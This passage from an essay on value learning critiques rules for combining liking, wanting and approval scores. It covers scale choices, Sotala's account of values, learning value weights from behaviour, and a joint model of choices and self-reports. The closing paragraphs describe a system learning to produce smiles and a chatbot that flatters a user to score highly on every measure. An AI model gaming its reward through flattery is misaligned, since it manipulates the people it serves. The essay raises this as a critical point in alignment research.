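The threshold rule violates unanimity, although the proposers claim that it satisfies all three conditions. Compare a state with scores of (−4, −4, −0.5), in the order liking, wanting and approving, with one that scores (−3.9, −3.9, 0). In the first, no score is below −5 and approval is negative, so R is −0.5. In the second, approval has reached 0, so R is the average, −2.6. An assistant maximising R would therefore choose the first state, even though Bob likes, wants and approves of it less than the second.

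The rule fails because it switches from approval to the average at a point where the average can be much lower. The thresholds could also mean that averaging starts only when the lowest score reaches 0, but that version fails too, because it gives (−0.1, −0.1, 9) a score of 9 and (0, 0, 9.1) a score of about 3.

A small change repairs the rule. The total becomes the average minus 10 points for every point by which the lowest score falls below −5. Raising all three scores now always raises the total, and Bob's states keep the same order, with totals of −6.3, 0.67 and 1.67. This is a heavy penalty rather than an absolute veto, and someone has to decide how heavy it should be.

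### Why a common scale is a value judgement

All these rules assume that points of liking, wanting and approval are comparable. Expressions, behaviour and ratings don't come in the same units, so the proposal is to rescale the three functions first. The choice of scale determines how much each type counts.

Suppose Bob likes cake 2 points more than fruit but approves of fruit 3 points more than cake. Across the states on the researchers' list, his liking ranges over 4 points and his approval over 10. If the researchers rescale both ranges to 10 points, the gap in liking becomes 5 and the gap in approval stays at 3, so cake wins. If they then add a painful visit to the dentist to the list, and this extends the original range of liking to 10 points, the gap in liking is only 2 and fruit wins, even though Bob's opinion of cake and fruit hasn't changed. This reversal violates independence of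 irrelevant alternatives, a condition from voting theory that the proposers mention, under which a third option should not change the order of the other two.

Giving each type the same range also assumes that the best and worst states differ as much in pleasure as in approval. That may be wrong for someone with mild pleasures and strong principles. Other rescaling methods, such as dividing by the typical variation, rely on a similar assumption.

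The choice of scale also affects how strongly the squared rule penalises inequality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rule ranks a state with scores of (90, 50, 10) below one with scores of (50, 50, 50) until approval in the first state rises from 10 to 30. If every score is divided by 10, approval needs to rise only from 1 to about 1.16.

The researchers who proposed this approach suggest weighting each function by how accurately it can be measured. But a function that is easier to measure isn't necessarily more important. Behaviour is usually the easiest to record, so an assistant would tend to give it the most weight, even where a person most regrets what she does.

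Another difficulty is that, according to evidence cited in the proposal, people give more weight to liking in the short term and to approval in the long term. If the daily discount factor is 0.5 for liking and 0.9 for approval, the two count equally today, but approval counts about 19 times as much five days ahead. A single reward function cannot reproduce this unless the state includes the time. An assistant that recalculated its plan every day might decide on Monday that Bob should skip Saturday's dessert, then serve it to him on Saturday.

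### Sotala's definition of human values

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) gives one of these types priority and objects that preference orderings ignore the reasons behind a choice. In a game called Less Is More, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the treats from whichever tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five even though they understand the rule. A learner that went by their behaviour would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

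The reasons behind preferences also matter when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Passing aeroplanes hardly affected people's reasons for caring about owning land, but a learner could infer this only if it had modelled those reasons and not just recorded earlier preferences.

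Sotala defines human values as concepts that people associate with past rewards and have come to value for their own sake. He suggests that affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept, encodes at least part of the brain's value function. For example, someone attacked in a street may later feel afraid when they think of walking there. The fear spreads to situations that might lead to the street, much as a reinforcement learner passes estimates of reward back to earlier states.

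A system based on this definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding or painful, including emotions and moral intuitions as well as food and injury. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would judge its own actions the same way, so it could not rewire Bob's brain to make him love lettuce unless that was acceptable under his present values.

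Sotala favours liking over wanting because he thinks wanting without liking resembles an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a "preliminary conjecture". He doesn't treat approval as a separate type, and explains an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user. Similarly, Mira may dislike tonight's scales but feel warmly about being a cellist. A camera might detect the dislike, but to detect the warmth, someone would have to get her to think about being a cellist.

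A feeling based on past rewards can also be out of date. It is closer to anticipated satisfaction than to experienced value, and Mira's lukewarm feeling about practice may be the underestimate that keeps her scrolling. Sotala acknowledges that his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

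A designer might try to learn the rule for combining the functions from data instead of choosing one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this for values such as efficiency and sustainability. Each value has its own reward function, and a person's overall reward is a weighted sum of them. The structure is similar to having separate functions for liking, wanting and approving, although these values are qualities of an outcome rather than psychological types.

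In their example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway, although it scores worse on efficiency. If the researchers measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve. The totals would then be −4.6 and −4.8, and she would drive through the city with the same weights. For this reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn readers to interpret the weights with care.

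In the first stage, experts compare pairs of behaviours on a single value and say how much better one is than the other. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each answer into the size of the gap, so an answer of 0.88 means a gap of 2 points. Rankings alone would not be enough, because a weighted sum depends on the sizes of the gaps. In the second stage, the learner keeps the reward functions from the first stage fixed and uses IRL to find the weights that best reproduce a particular person's behaviour.

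The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, against saving as many people as possible. The learner recovered the weights they gave these two values to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's and cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner reproduced every driver's routes exactly but often got the weights wrong. For one driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, but it still predicted her preferences between randomly selected routes correctly 95 per cent of the time.

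The weights were wrong because roads that saved time usually also saved fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. The learner would make mistakes if the roads that saved time no longer saved fuel. For example, if the driver bought an electric car that used less energy at low speeds, the learner would predict that she would give up some time to save energy, although she doesn't care about sustainability.

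No people took part in these tests. A computer generated both the experts' comparisons and the behaviour, and the algorithm that learned the weights received the exact frequency of every action instead of a sample. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum for whole societies, giving each agent its own weights, which add up to 1. These weights represent only relative importance, so they would not show whether Tom cared more than Mira about every value.

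We cannot learn how to weight liking, wanting and approving from behaviour alone. The wanting function already comes from behaviour, so choosing the weights that best predict behaviour would give it all the weight. Finding out how much liking and approval ought to count requires evidence other than what people do.

### A joint model of choices and reports

Another approach is to model how each kind of data arises. The following model is an illustration. For two activities, A and B, let S be anticipated satisfaction, C effort cost and E experienced value. Choices follow the Boltzmann rule, and a report afterwards reflects experienced value, plus a personal bias b in using the scale, plus random noise ε:

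ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β[(S_A − C_A) − (S_B − C_B)]

report_A = E_A + b + ε

A person's forecasts on the same scale can help connect the two equations. If her bias is the same before and after the activity, each forecast equals S + b.

This example uses Mira's original figures, with practice as A, scrolling as B, and a bias of −1. On ordinary evenings, the log-odds that she practises are −1. When she leaves the cello out, they rise to 1, so the effort of setting up is equivalent to 2/β points on her rating scale. To find β, the learner offers her two pieces that take equal effort and that she forecasts at 6 and 5. She picks the first 73 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1 for a gap of 1 point. β is therefore 1, and the effort of setting up offsets 2 points of forecast enjoyment.

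She also forecasts 4 for practice and 2 for scrolling, a gap of 2. The log-odds on an ordinary evening are −1, so practice must take 3 points more effort than scrolling. Her later reports average 7 and 1, a gap of 6. Subtracting the extra effort leaves practice 3 points better than scrolling, which matches her true figures.

Tom makes the same choices as Mira, but his reports are different. If his bias is 2, his reports average 4 for practice and 5 for the feed. His forecasts differ by the same amount, so the learner infers that the two activities take him equal effort. An assistant could therefore help Mira by getting the cello out and leave Tom to his feed. It could not have worked this out from their choices alone.

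| Evidence | What it determines | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Choices under fixed conditions | β times the gap in satisfaction minus effort | Satisfaction, effort and β |
| Choices as effort varies | That effort relative to the rest of the gap | Any effort that stays fixed, and the unit |
| Forecasts, combined with choices | The gap in anticipated satisfaction, and effort in rating points | Biases that differ between activities |
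| Later reports | The gap in experienced value | The level of experienced value and b |

Estimating the gap between two activities takes more reports when the reports are noisy, but it is still possible. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, 18 reports on each activity give the estimated gap a standard error of 1 point.

The constant bias b is harmless because it cancels out when the learner compares two activities. This helps to answer an objection to using regret as evidence of what people value. In *Literature Review*, a survey of what AI safety researchers have written about human values, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine someone with a disorder that makes her regret every choice, and they conclude that her regret would be no evidence of her preferences. In the joint model, she has a very low b. Her reports remain informative as long as she regrets some choices more than others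 and doesn't give every one the lowest possible rating.

A bias that applies to only one activity is harder to remove. If Mira thinks a cellist ought to enjoy practising, she may add 2 points to every report about it. The learner will then estimate a gap of 8 instead of 6 and cannot tell whether the extra 2 points reflect approval or enjoyment. As before, b may drift over time, and Mira's b does not reveal Tom's. Like the original table, the calculation assumes that experienced value excludes the strain of practising.

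The model leaves out "wanting", but it gives us a better way to look for wanting than IRL alone. If Mira scrolls more often when her phone buzzes, even though her forecasts and the effort haven't changed, something else must explain the increase. It could be incentive salience, but a message she felt obliged to answer would have the same effect. Testing whether a meaningless buzz also makes her scroll more would help separate the two.

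### Conflicts, categories and cameras

A rule for combining liking, wanting and approving may need to be as complicated as the values it is meant to represent. On most evenings, Mira might want her enjoyment to count for more than her approval. In the week before her sister's wedding, she might want her promise to come first, unless a friend was in hospital. To handle all such cases correctly, a rule would need to contain much of what the learner was trying to find out. The proposers suggest asking people how they want their own preferences combined, or testing a rule where mistakes do little harm. Both suggestions are sensible, but most of the difficulty remains.

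Separate scores can still be useful without such a rule. The proposers point out that when the scores conflict, an assistant can treat the conflict as a warning that one of its measurements may be wrong, and ask the person. Bob could then say whether he wants the biscuits in the cupboard. Using the three functions this way seems better than using any of the formulas.

The three types may also be the wrong ones. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The proposal's "approving" spans at least the last three. A soldier may also obey an order that he doesn't like, want or approve of. The categories need to improve a learner's predictions, but they don't have to match the brain's divisions. Separating anticipated satisfaction from effort does improve predictions, because only effort should change when Mira leaves the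 cello out.

The proposal makes the types difficult to test because it measures each one differently. Kanwal and Tran note that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. People's behaviour may therefore conflict with their ratings even if both reflect the same underlying preference. Researchers could check for this by measuring each type in at least two ways, for instance by asking people both how much they enjoyed an evening and how much they approved of it.

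Recordings of faces and bodies are the most troubling source of data. A living-room camera meant to capture its owner's reaction to the furniture would also record visitors, arguments and illness. The proposal also includes filming taxi drivers at work, who might find it hard to refuse if their employer asked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that even comparisons and records of behaviour can be sensitive enough to need privacy guarantees. The recordings could also mislead. Mira may frown throughout a difficult passage because she is absorbed in it, and people who know that smiling gets them more of something can smile on purpose.

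A system can learn to produce smiles too. The proposers argue that using several measures reduces this risk, since a system would have to exploit all of them at once. That works only if the measures fail in different ways. A chatbot that flatters Mira might make her smile, bring her back the next day and get her approval, so all three functions would give it a high reward whether or not it served her well.
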